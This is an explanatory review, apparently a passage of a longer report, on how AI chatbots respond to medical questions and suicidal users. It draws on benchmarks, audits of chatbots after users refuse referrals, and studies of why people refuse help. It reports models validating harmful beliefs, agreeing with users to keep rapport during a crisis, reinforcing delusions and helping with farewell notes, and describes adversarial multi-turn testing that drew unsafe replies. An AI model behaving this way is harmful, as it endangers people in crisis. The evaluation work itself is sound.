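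Some of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Doctors interview patients because a patient may not know which details matter.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and left users to choose among them. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

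The models made mistakes of their own. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave part of an American telephone number and then recommended the Australian emergency number, although all the participants lived in the United Kingdom.

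Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, a common and much cheaper way to test assistants. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. Scores on medical exam questions were no better a guide. A developer relying on either kind of test could easily overestimate how safe a product would be in use.

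The models in the study date from 2024. Newer ones judge written cases better and may also ask better questions, but they may not improve people's decisions, which also depend on what users tell the model and whether they follow its advice. Each group supplied only 600 answers, too few to rule out a small benefit.

Its participants were calm volunteers reading about someone else's symptoms, and all ten scenarios concerned physical problems, from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. Unlike these volunteers, a person in a suicidal crisis may well have a reason to hide something, and the assistant may not learn the most important fact unless it asks directly.

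## Do AI assistants recognise a suicidal crisis and offer usable help?

The leading AI assistants of 2026 usually recognise a suicidal crisis and rarely say anything dangerous in reply. They are less reliable at asking about the risk, calming the person, and naming help that the person can use, all of which a good response also requires. An assistant may recognise the risk and do none of these, much as crisis line counsellors can get better at supporting callers without asking more about their suicide plans.

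### How DistressBench works

The most detailed test so far is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026), which scored 25 language models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages, which cover 23 kinds of situation, including suicide planning, psychosis and grief. Each conversation has its own marking scheme of 6 to 20 criteria, such as giving the number of the 988 crisis line. A clinician weighted each criterion from 1 to 20 by its importance in that conversation. A language model drafted most of the schemes, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own.

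Three language models then judge whether a reply meets each criterion, and the majority decides. The score for a conversation is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For example, a reply that met criteria weighted 18 and 12 but missed one weighted 10 would score 30 out of 40, or 75%.

| Selected models | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 (highest) | Meta | 88.4% |
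| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 68.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (lowest) | Meta | 41.2% |

The median model scored 71.4%. Small differences in score mean little, because 14 of the 25 models fall into two groups whose members the test cannot distinguish. The clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians had the marking scheme in front of them, so their score shows that a reply can meet the criteria without showing that a clinician's normally would.

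These scores mostly reflect partial credit. Muse Spark 1.2 met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, and the median across the models was 2.3%, so almost every chatbot will fail a test that requires every criterion to be met. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, reports that none of the 29 mental health chatbots in a 2025 study met its full standard for responding to a crisis. Moen writes for an app company with an interest in the subject, and the result does not show how far each chatbot fell short.

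### Restraint and action

The criteria fall into seven groups, and the models did far better at avoiding harm than at doing something useful.

| What the criteria require | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| No shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| No harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
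| Steps to calm the person | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The bottom row is the least important, because the drafting template put a disclaimer criterion into every marking scheme and clinicians later cut its share of the total weight to about 5%. The weak result for calming people is more serious. Several models met more than 85% of the criteria for compassion but less than half of those for calming, so a distressed user would get a kind reply that suggested little they could do.

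Models seem able to do better than this. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models their own replies beside replies that met a criterion theirs had missed. For 85% of the weight lost on missed criteria, the model could identify the better reply when given the criterion, but did not choose it when asked only which message was better to send. Models often defended the omission, most commonly when they had left out crisis resources. The omissions therefore seem to come more from a different judgement of what a good reply contains than from an inability to write one. The model's judgement may sometimes be right, and the experiment cannot establish which judgement is clinically correct.

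### Noticing the risk

Most current models notice a crisis, but Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognising distress, so it often replied as if nothing were wrong.

Older models had most trouble with questions of intermediate risk. In 2025, a team led by McBain put 30 questions, which clinicians had sorted by risk, to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, asking each model every question 100 times. According to a 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered the very-low-risk questions, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. Between those extremes, their behaviour did not reliably follow the clinicians' ratings.

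Difficulty with questions of intermediate risk matters because many people who mention suicide to an assistant probably do so ambiguously. The study also measured only whether the chatbot answered the question. A chatbot that declines a dangerous question and adds nothing has recognised the risk but given the person no help.

The same review describes a study of veterans' cases by Lauderdale and colleagues, in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high, compared with mental health professionals. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, which avoids under-triage but would be useless for deciding whom to see first.

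Newer models may cope better with ambiguity. In DistressBench, the average score was 71.6% when the user's intent was vague and 70.7% when it was explicit. But the replies barely improved as the danger grew, whereas a triage service would want its best responses to go to the people in most danger. Models averaged 70.0% for users planning to harm themselves and 71.9% for those already acting on such a plan.

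### Asking about it

DistressBench has no separate score for asking about suicide, but *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) does. It is an automated evaluation from Spring Health, a mental health company. One language model plays a user who may be suicidal, the chatbot under test replies, and another language model grades the conversation. The grader assesses whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it with a direct question, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and respects the limits of an AI.

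Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked the AI grader against clinicians on 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The grader found a high potential for harm in half of the conversations because the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. Some of the simulated users showed no sign of risk, so the failure rate among those who needed to be asked must have been above half.

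Human helpers did about as badly in the American calls that Mishara's team monitored, but Lifeline counsellors in California later asked about suicide more often. Training and a written standard may explain some of the difference, and both should be easier to apply to a chatbot than to thousands of volunteers.

An assistant that does not ask whether a user is suicidal may give a crisis number to someone who was quoting a song, or relaxation tips to someone with a suicide plan.

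### Naming help that the person can use

The main finding of DistressBench is that models missed at least one resource action the clinician had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service, in 35.3% of the conversations where they met every criterion for recognising the crisis (12,824 of 36,337). Those 36,337 conversations were about two-thirds of the total across all models and repeated runs. Muse Spark 1.2 missed an action in 15.9% of the conversations where it fully recognised the crisis, and the weakest model in 69.6%.

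An assistant that misses one action may still offer help. Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 of these incomplete conversations. A language model coded them, and an author checked some of its coding.

| Help offered in the 200 incomplete conversations | Share |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
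| A crisis line or emergency service, anywhere | 77.0% |
| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

The 5.5% is a share of the incomplete conversations, not of all conversations. Out of every 1,000 conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, about 353 would miss a resource action, but only about 19 would offer no route to human help. About nine more would offer a route that did not match the danger, such as suggesting therapy to someone at imminent risk.

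In the same month, Nix (2026) reported on new research in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* and wrote that chatbots frequently fail to refer people to resources. DistressBench supports the milder conclusion that assistants usually refer people somewhere but often give generic or incomplete directions.

The scoring rule also makes the gap look larger because it counts only the final reply. In 21% of the incomplete conversations with several turns, the model had offered a route to help earlier and not repeated it. A user could scroll up to find the number, but someone who has become more desperate since the first message may need to see it again. VERA-MH, by contrast, marks a chatbot down for repetitive replies, so an assistant tuned for one test could lose marks on the other.

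VERA-MH found more basic failures. In 23.3% of its conversations, the grader marked the chatbot as potentially harmful because it did not offer mental health resources and encourage the user to contact someone they trusted. In 12.2%, the chatbot did not direct the user to a specific, valid crisis service open at all hours. The chatbots it tested were older than most of those in DistressBench, which may explain part of the difference.

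### Longer conversations

People rarely tell an assistant everything in one message. Models averaged 74.2% on the 299 DistressBench conversations with one user message and 68.5% on the 419 with more than one, nearly all of which had three.

This drop does not prove that models get worse as a conversation continues, because the longer cases may be harder or their marking schemes may be more demanding. Rein and colleagues tried to locate the decline by asking clinicians to rate the safety of each reply, but the clinicians agreed with one another hardly more than they would by chance, so the researchers withdrew the analysis. The user's messages also followed a fixed script whatever the assistant wrote, so the test cannot show how an assistant responds when a person turns down its suggestion.

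Much longer conversations give more reason for concern. In a separate set of 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, testers tried to lead Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite into unsafe replies and succeeded in 18. The most common fault, found in 15 conversations, was agreeing with the user to keep up rapport during a crisis. Because the testers were trying to cause failures and used one small model, the result does not estimate how often ordinary users would receive unsafe replies. It does show that a model can respond well to an opening message and still give unsafe replies after an hour of pressure.

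### Companion platforms

Some people confide in companion apps, which offer a character to befriend or date instead of a general assistant. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (October 2026), Liao, Lim and colleagues compared two such apps with four general-purpose models, using the public versions available between May and July. Most of the team work for Singapore's media and technology regulator.

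A language model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, first with suicidal thoughts and then with an explicit plan. This produced 960 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5.4 graded every reply for nine harmful behaviours, including minimising the problem, validating harmful beliefs and taking the place of professional care.

| Product | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
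|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The character presented as a therapist did worst, although that description might well lead a user in crisis to choose it. Even the two safest products showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations (48.3% for GPT-5.5 and 46.7% for Claude Sonnet 5).

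Recognising the danger did not prevent harm. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85.0% of conversations but had one of the worst records. When the simulated user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, the share of conversations with five or more instances of harm rose from 65% to 100% for Grok and fell from 23.3% to 10.0% for GPT-5.5. The companion apps often responded without judgement, but they made far fewer crisis referrals than the general models (5.4% against 82.9%).

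The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours but did not review GPT-5.4's grading of the conversations, and GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as one of the products it graded. Any resulting bias could change the order of GPT-5.5 and Claude, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 10% to 85%.

### What newer models have changed

The clearest comparison over time comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The conversations tested 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed people to human support more often than older ones did. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to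 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

The remaining problems tend to arise when a user presents the crisis as a task. Recent models still help with creative writing about suicide when the details suggest that it concerns the user, and they occasionally help with farewell notes. In Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says that models are poor at detecting such cases and that "they'll still help with the task". A telephone handler would seldom face this problem because people don't call crisis lines for help with writing.

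Transluce also found that the apps most people use were not generally safer than the models developers can access directly, except that the apps displayed banners with crisis resources. That advantage is limited if the banners appear as inconsistently as the one in ChatGPT Health did.

Newer versions of a model do not always score higher. Muse Spark 1.3 scored lower on DistressBench than version 1.2. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% against Fable 5's 69.4%, but only because it left fewer messages unanswered. Some kind of filter made Fable 5 return a blank reply in up to 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. In the conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored 2.3 percentage points lower. The researchers could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic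 or to the service they used to access the model, and people using the Claude app may never encounter it.

### The companies' own figures

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that an update of 3 October 2025 led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* reports a 52% reduction in undesired replies for suicide and self-harm.

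| When | Who measured | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 52% fewer undesired replies on suicide and self-harm |
| May–July 2026 | Liao and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | At least one harmful behaviour in 48.3% of conversations |
| October 2026 | Rein and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | 76.4% of weighted criteria met |

The three results are consistent with one another. A 52% reduction could mean that bad replies fell from 40% of all replies to 19%, or from 4% to 2%, so it does not show how many remain. OpenAI also judged replies against its own guidelines, whereas the outside researchers used criteria from clinicians or public-health frameworks. Transluce's results support the claim that the models improved.

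OpenAI has since broadened its testing. For the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, it ran its mental health tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which most users get, and published its first dedicated tests for users under 18. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented an open benchmark built with more than 80 licensed experts. The benchmark covers everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies, so a model could score well overall and still respond poorly in a crisis.

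A similar problem affects general health benchmarks. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, examined 18,707 consumer questions from six of them. Fewer than 0.7% concerned self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and most of those came from old forum posts rather than chatbot conversations. A company can therefore report an excellent health score for a model that it has barely tested on questions from suicidal users.

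### How far the scores can be trusted

No real person in crisis took part in any of these tests. Clinicians who read the VERA-MH conversations found the simulated users' problems mostly realistic (a median of 4 out of 5) but their communication less so (3 out of 5), and some noticed that the simulated users repeated themselves. The simulated users also had difficulty withholding information. Bentley and colleagues had instructed them to disclose a little, a moderate amount or a lot, but clinicians' ratings matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time. People who disclose little are the hardest for an assistant to recognise, so a test that represents them badly may overstate the assistant's performance.

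Language models did most of the grading. On VERA-MH, the main AI grader's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another (0.77). But the four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as graders flagged only 77% to 85% of the replies that clinicians considered potentially harmful, depending on the model, and so missed roughly one in five. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and a check by outside clinicians would be more convincing.

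Clinicians also disagree about what a good reply is. When two clinicians' ratings differed on VERA-MH, they were most often "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. On DistressBench, clinicians agreed least about whether a reply had recognised the distress, partly because the instructions were unclear about whether the reply had to acknowledge it explicitly or could simply act on it.

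Longer replies also have an advantage because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and adjusting for length drops it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes space, but someone in acute distress may not read 747 words. VERA-MH marks down replies that present help in an overwhelming way, which seems closer to what such a person needs.

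Nobody has shown that a higher score on any of these tests means fewer suicide attempts or more calls to a crisis line. The closest evidence is weak. On DistressBench, replies that clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, compared with 58.2% for replies they would not send, and the clinicians hardly agreed on which replies they would send. Researchers have linked NHS 111 calls to hospital records to see what happened to the callers, but these benchmarks don't track what happens after the assistant's last message.

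## What should an assistant do when a person refuses the help it suggests?

An assistant should expect refusal, because most people who receive a crisis referral do not use it. The most promising response is to stay in the conversation, check whether the person is in immediate danger, and ask why they don't want the help. Current assistants rarely do all three, and nobody has tested whether doing so would lead more people to accept help.

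### How few people follow a referral

Fewer than half of Lifeline callers follow up a referral, even after speaking to a trained counsellor. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, found that follow-up depends heavily on whether the caller already knows the service. Of the suicidal callers referred back to a professional they already knew, 68.1% went, though many of them may have had an appointment anyway. Of those referred to a mental health service that was new to them, only 14.3% tried it.

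The figures are mostly lower online, where no counsellor has persuaded the person to accept help. About 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% of them score in the severe range but fewer than 10% continue to the page about contacting the helpline. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied Koko, a peer-support app that shows crisis services to users whose posts suggest a crisis. Only 21.8% of users the app asked said they were "very likely" to use those services.

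Social media platforms also show sources of help to people who search for self-harm content. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* reports that 34.0% of survey respondents had contacted one of these sources, and 52.8% felt that the sources were not relevant to them. Almost 80% said they would be more likely to accept help by text or message than from a helpline. Some people who refuse to call a helpline may therefore still accept help by text, and an assistant can offer them a text line.

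### Why people refuse

Help negation is the tendency of people with suicidal thoughts to refuse or avoid available help. One explanation, described by Jaroszewski and colleagues, is that suicidal thoughts and the distress around them make people more avoidant and distort their thinking, so they are worse at solving problems when they most need to. A participant in the interview study *Person-centred suicide prevention* recalled being unable to answer when staff asked about going into hospital, and recognised only later that admission had been necessary.

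Suicidal people may be no more likely to refuse help than other people in crisis. In the 2012 study by Gould and colleagues, 51.9% of suicidal callers used a mental health service after a referral to one, compared with 51.2% of callers in other kinds of crisis. But everyone in the study had rung a crisis line, so it could not include people who avoid help altogether.

Help negation also has limited use for an assistant, because it describes the refusal but not the person's reason for it. Varadarajan and colleagues asked their 202 respondents why they had turned to AI instead of a person for emotional support.

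| Reason | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry somebody | 62.4% |
| Expected judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the concern serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

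People gave these reasons for choosing AI, but they would probably refuse a referral for the same reasons. Far more people mentioned being a burden than having nobody to tell, so many of them must have had someone they trusted and wanted to protect. The fear of telling a professional was sometimes practical. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that being admitted to hospital would leave nobody to watch him.

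Koko users who were not "very likely" to use a crisis service most often said they just wanted to chat (53.1%), while 42.5% did not want anyone to call the police and 19.7% did not trust professionals. Fear of a forced rescue also affects people who do contact a service. Young adults interviewed for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* adjusted how much they disclosed in their messages to get support without police or an ambulance.

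Among Lifeline callers who had not used a mental health service after a referral, 41.2% of suicidal callers and 23.2% of other crisis callers gave a financial reason. Almost a third of the two groups combined mentioned distrust of providers, a bad experience with them or stigma. The most common reason, which about half gave, was that the problem was not serious or that they could handle it themselves.

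### What 17 chatbots did after a refusal

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) is the first audit of what chatbots do after a refusal. In September 2026, the researchers held 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies, 2,550 in total. Every conversation opened with a message expressing passive suicidal ideation, active ideation or an intent to die. When the chatbot suggested outside help, the simulated user declined it, for instance by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot.

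The user refused again after each reply that contained a referral, up to ten times. After a reply without one, or after the tenth refusal, the user asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history. The researchers defined persistence as the number of refusals after which the chatbot still recommended outside help. They counted almost any pointer to another person as a recommendation, including a passing mention of a crisis line.

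All 2,550 conversations included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, with a mean persistence of 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 9.94 out of a possible 10. Eight chatbots stopped after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations.

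Persistence turned out to be a poor guide to whether a chatbot kept checking on the user's safety.

| Chatbot | Conversations still referring after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject | Replies after the change of subject that asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
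| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 54.7% | 53.9% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 34.0% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% | 22.7% |

When users refused help, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it but hardly ever asked whether they were safe. The four Claude models asked about safety in at least 90% of their replies to refusals but rarely recommended outside help. However, Claude Opus 5.5 returned to the referral in 76.0% of conversations after the subject changed. GPT-5.6 Luna both recommended help and asked about safety, but it also asked about safety in nine out of ten replies about medieval history, which may drive some people away.

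Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help after a user had refused it, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user. Some others guessed at the reason and addressed it, for instance by saying that a service was free and confidential, but that does little for someone who is afraid of the police.

Chatbots were somewhat more persistent when the user had expressed greater danger. They persisted through an average of 3.0 refusals after passive ideation and 4.3 after a stated intent to die. After the change of subject, they brought up outside help again in 40.0% of the passive conversations and 68.4% of those about intent. In the remaining conversations about intent, almost a third, the chatbot discussed the new subject, castles, and never mentioned outside help again.

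### Whether newer versions are worse

Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of consecutive versions, and the newer version persisted less in every pair. The largest declines were in the two OpenAI lines, where mean persistence fell by about half. The Claude models started near zero and could not fall much further, and Gemini Flash fell only slightly, from near the maximum.

The newer versions are not necessarily less safe. In two of the five pairs, Claude Opus and GPT Sol, the newer version was more likely than the old one to bring the referral back after the change of subject. Nepal and colleagues also describe how persistent a chatbot should be as an open question.

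The measure is limited because the count stopped at the first reply without a referral, and the script then moved on. A chatbot that used one reply to ask what was wrong, and would have returned to the crisis line in the next, would score the same as one that had dropped the subject. The figures on safety questions have a similar limit, because a chatbot that stopped referring at once had only one reply in which to ask.

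Real people also explain, soften or reverse a refusal, but the simulated user repeated much the same thing whatever the chatbot wrote. The researchers tested the models only in English and through a developer interface, without the instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add. Their main result is still solid, because the two AI judges that coded the replies agreed in 98.6% of cases on whether a reply contained a referral, and coding errors could not produce a difference as wide as 0.01 to 9.94.

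### What people at risk want

Varadarajan and colleagues asked respondents to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves and partly want to. The most popular reply was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show standard crisis resources. Respondents disagreed most about immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

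The researchers then scored how strongly each respondent preferred replies that offered crisis resources or a handover over replies that continued the conversation. The score is the average rank of the three conversational replies minus the average rank of the three resource or handover replies. It ranges from +3, for someone who ranked all three resource or handover replies above the conversational ones, to −3, for someone who ranked them all below.

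| Respondents | Average score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 |

The preference for escalation was weakest in the group most likely to need it. Their average score of +0.07 was almost exactly neutral, though an average can hide strong views on both sides. They were also ranking replies to an imaginary message and might choose differently in a real crisis. The result therefore does not justify withholding crisis numbers from people at high risk. But it suggests that a handover designed to please people who have never been suicidal may put off the people who need it.

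Respondents rated seven qualities in an assistant's emotional support, placing honesty about its uncertainty and limits first and warmth last. They also valued respectful pushback and being asked what kind of help they wanted.

### When the assistant becomes the main support

In one conversation from the audit, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers to a user who might want to die. When the user declined them, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The reply also asked about the user's safety, and many people would find it kind, but the assistant cannot keep its promise to stay if the user stops typing.

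Chatbots that stopped referring users to help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The rank correlation was −0.80, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. This is the least secure of the audit's main findings, because it is hard to judge whether a reply presents the chatbot this way. The study's coding model labelled 35.0% of a sample of replies as doing so, while three other models labelled between 14.5% and 28.0%.

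Of the 202 adults surveyed, 16.3% said that AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The survey cannot show whether AI replaced other support or whether these people had none to begin with. People whose chatbot acted like a therapist, promised confidentiality or encouraged them to keep talking to it relied on it more.

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* suggests that young people who feel helped by a chatbot may put off seeking help from a person while their symptoms get worse. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with depression or anxiety where they would turn if they had suicidal thoughts. According to Nepal and colleagues' summary, willingness to ask a chatbot appeared largely unrelated to willingness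 to ask other people. If chatbots were replacing human help, we might expect people who favour one to avoid the other, though a sample of 58 could easily miss such a pattern.

An assistant's support can also help. Of the 107 survey respondents who considered it very important that AI help them stay safe from urges to harm themselves, 61% said it did so often or almost every time. An assistant that withdrew to avoid dependence might take away support that is keeping a person alive.

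### Question, persuade, refer

Gatekeeper training is the closest thing to an established method for dealing with refusal. It teaches people who are not clinicians, such as teachers, to notice someone at risk of suicide and connect them with help. The best-known course is Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR). The gatekeeper asks directly about suicide, persuades the person to accept help, and helps them reach it. Persuading includes finding out what keeps them from accepting help and working on it together. In the version described in *Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe (SEYLE)*, a trial in schools, staff attended a two-hour lecture and an hour of role-play.

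Gatekeeper training reliably makes people feel more able to help, but it has a weaker effect on what they do. *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers’ cognitions and behaviours*, a systematic review, found three controlled trials that measured behaviour, two of which showed some benefit. In one trial, only staff who had already asked students about suicide before the training were asking more often a year later. In another, staff with QPR training questioned and referred fewer students than untrained staff. *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program* reports that appropriate referrals rose from 56% to 68% after training, an increase that could be due to chance.

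In *The Certified QPR Pathfinder Training Program* (2023), Quinnett, who works for the institute behind QPR, points to another weakness of the method, its reliance on mental health services that often do not exist or lack staff. A gatekeeper in a school can at least look for the student the next morning, which an assistant cannot do.

### Two trials of tackling the reasons

Two randomised trials have tested automated ways to address people's reasons for refusing help, although neither used a conversational AI assistant. In one, the Koko app asked users in the treatment group how likely they were to use the crisis services. Anyone who answered less than "very likely" could choose from a menu of common worries and read a short response to each. The control group saw only the list of services.

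Several hours later, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said they had used a crisis service, which is about one additional person for every 11 treated. But only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up question. If none of the people who didn't answer had used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or about one additional person for every 23 treated. The study relied on users' own reports, and one of its three researchers co-founded Koko.

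The Dutch trial is less encouraging. It randomised 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who were not already likely to contact the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for their reluctance, then half received a message tailored to it and half general advice. Among those who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group used the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the general-advice group, a difference that could be due to chance. The tailored group said they were slightly more likely to make contact later (2.78 against 2.55 on a five-point scale).

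The trials may not conflict, because both groups in the Dutch trial had to say what was stopping them, while on Koko only the treatment group did. If being asked is what helps, only the Koko trial would show a benefit. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their opening question alone could have caused the effect, but no trial has tested the question separately from the answer.

### Repeat, drop or ask

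**Repeating the referral** keeps a number on the screen for someone who may change their mind within the hour, and it takes the developer almost no effort. It is reasonable as a minimum, especially when the danger is high. But a person who has said they are afraid of the police learns nothing from seeing the same number a fifth time. In the survey, 64% of people who had received generic or repetitive replies said that AI should not respond that way, and those who received more of them reported worse outcomes. People in worse states may notice such replies more, but there is no evidence that repetition helps.

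**Dropping the referral and staying** respects the person's decision and may keep them talking through the worst of the crisis. But the assistant then doesn't suggest help again in that conversation, even if the person was too distressed to think clearly when they refused. It also leaves the assistant as their only support.

**Staying in the conversation and asking about safety and obstacles** lets the assistant learn from the refusal. In an invented example, a woman writes late at night that she keeps thinking about killing herself. The assistant gives her a crisis line and asks whether she might act on the thoughts tonight. "No, not tonight," she replies, "but I'm not ringing anyone. Can't I just talk here?"

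The assistant agrees to carry on and asks, "What puts you off ringing them?" She explains that the police came the last time she told someone. "That sounds frightening, and I can't promise it would never happen," it replies. "You could start by asking them when they would send someone." Then it asks whether anyone knows how bad things are. She mentions her sister but says she does not want to worry her.

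"You could keep it small," the assistant suggests, and offers a draft: "Having a rough night. Could you ring me tomorrow? You don't have to fix anything." She changes a few words and sends it. Before she goes, the assistant asks again whether she is safe tonight, repeats the crisis number in case the thoughts get stronger, and tells her that it cannot check on her once she closes the app.

If she had said she might act tonight, the assistant should have stopped exploring her reasons and focused on getting someone to her. Its honesty about the police also matters. Koko told its users that such rescues happen in fewer than 1% of cases, but that is an average over all callers, and Lifeline counsellors sent help without the caller's collaboration far more often when they judged the danger imminent. A reassurance that proves false could make this refusal her last contact with any service.

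The survey gives some support for suggesting the sister. People whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted, whereas suggesting professional help had no detectable link with contacting a professional. The first result may be because people with close friends receive that suggestion more often. Some people's relatives are also part of the danger, so the assistant has to ask whom the person feels safe contacting.

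Asking about obstacles is the best of the three policies on present evidence, but only slightly. The support for it consists of one positive trial with heavy dropout, a training method with mixed results, and the fact that people refuse for reasons that need different responses. No one has tested whether people are more likely to seek human help when an AI assistant asks about obstacles. It could also make them less likely to tell anyone else, because a chatbot that asks good questions is more pleasant to confide in.

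## What happens when an assistant alerts another person?

When a person in crisis will not contact anybody, the company behind an assistant can sometimes contact someone for them. The best evidence on how this works comes from a study of one wellness app, whose clinicians usually tried to make contact within minutes but never reached most of the people who had triggered an alert. Nobody appears to have published evidence that alerts from a general-purpose assistant make users safer.

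An assistant can bring in another person by four routes, which differ in who has to act and how much the other person knows.

| Route | Who makes contact | What the other person knows at the start | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed helpline | The user | Nothing | Banners in ChatGPT and Claude |
| Direct connection to a crisis counsellor | The user, with a single tap | Ideally, why the user needs help | Gemini's "one-touch" panel, in part |
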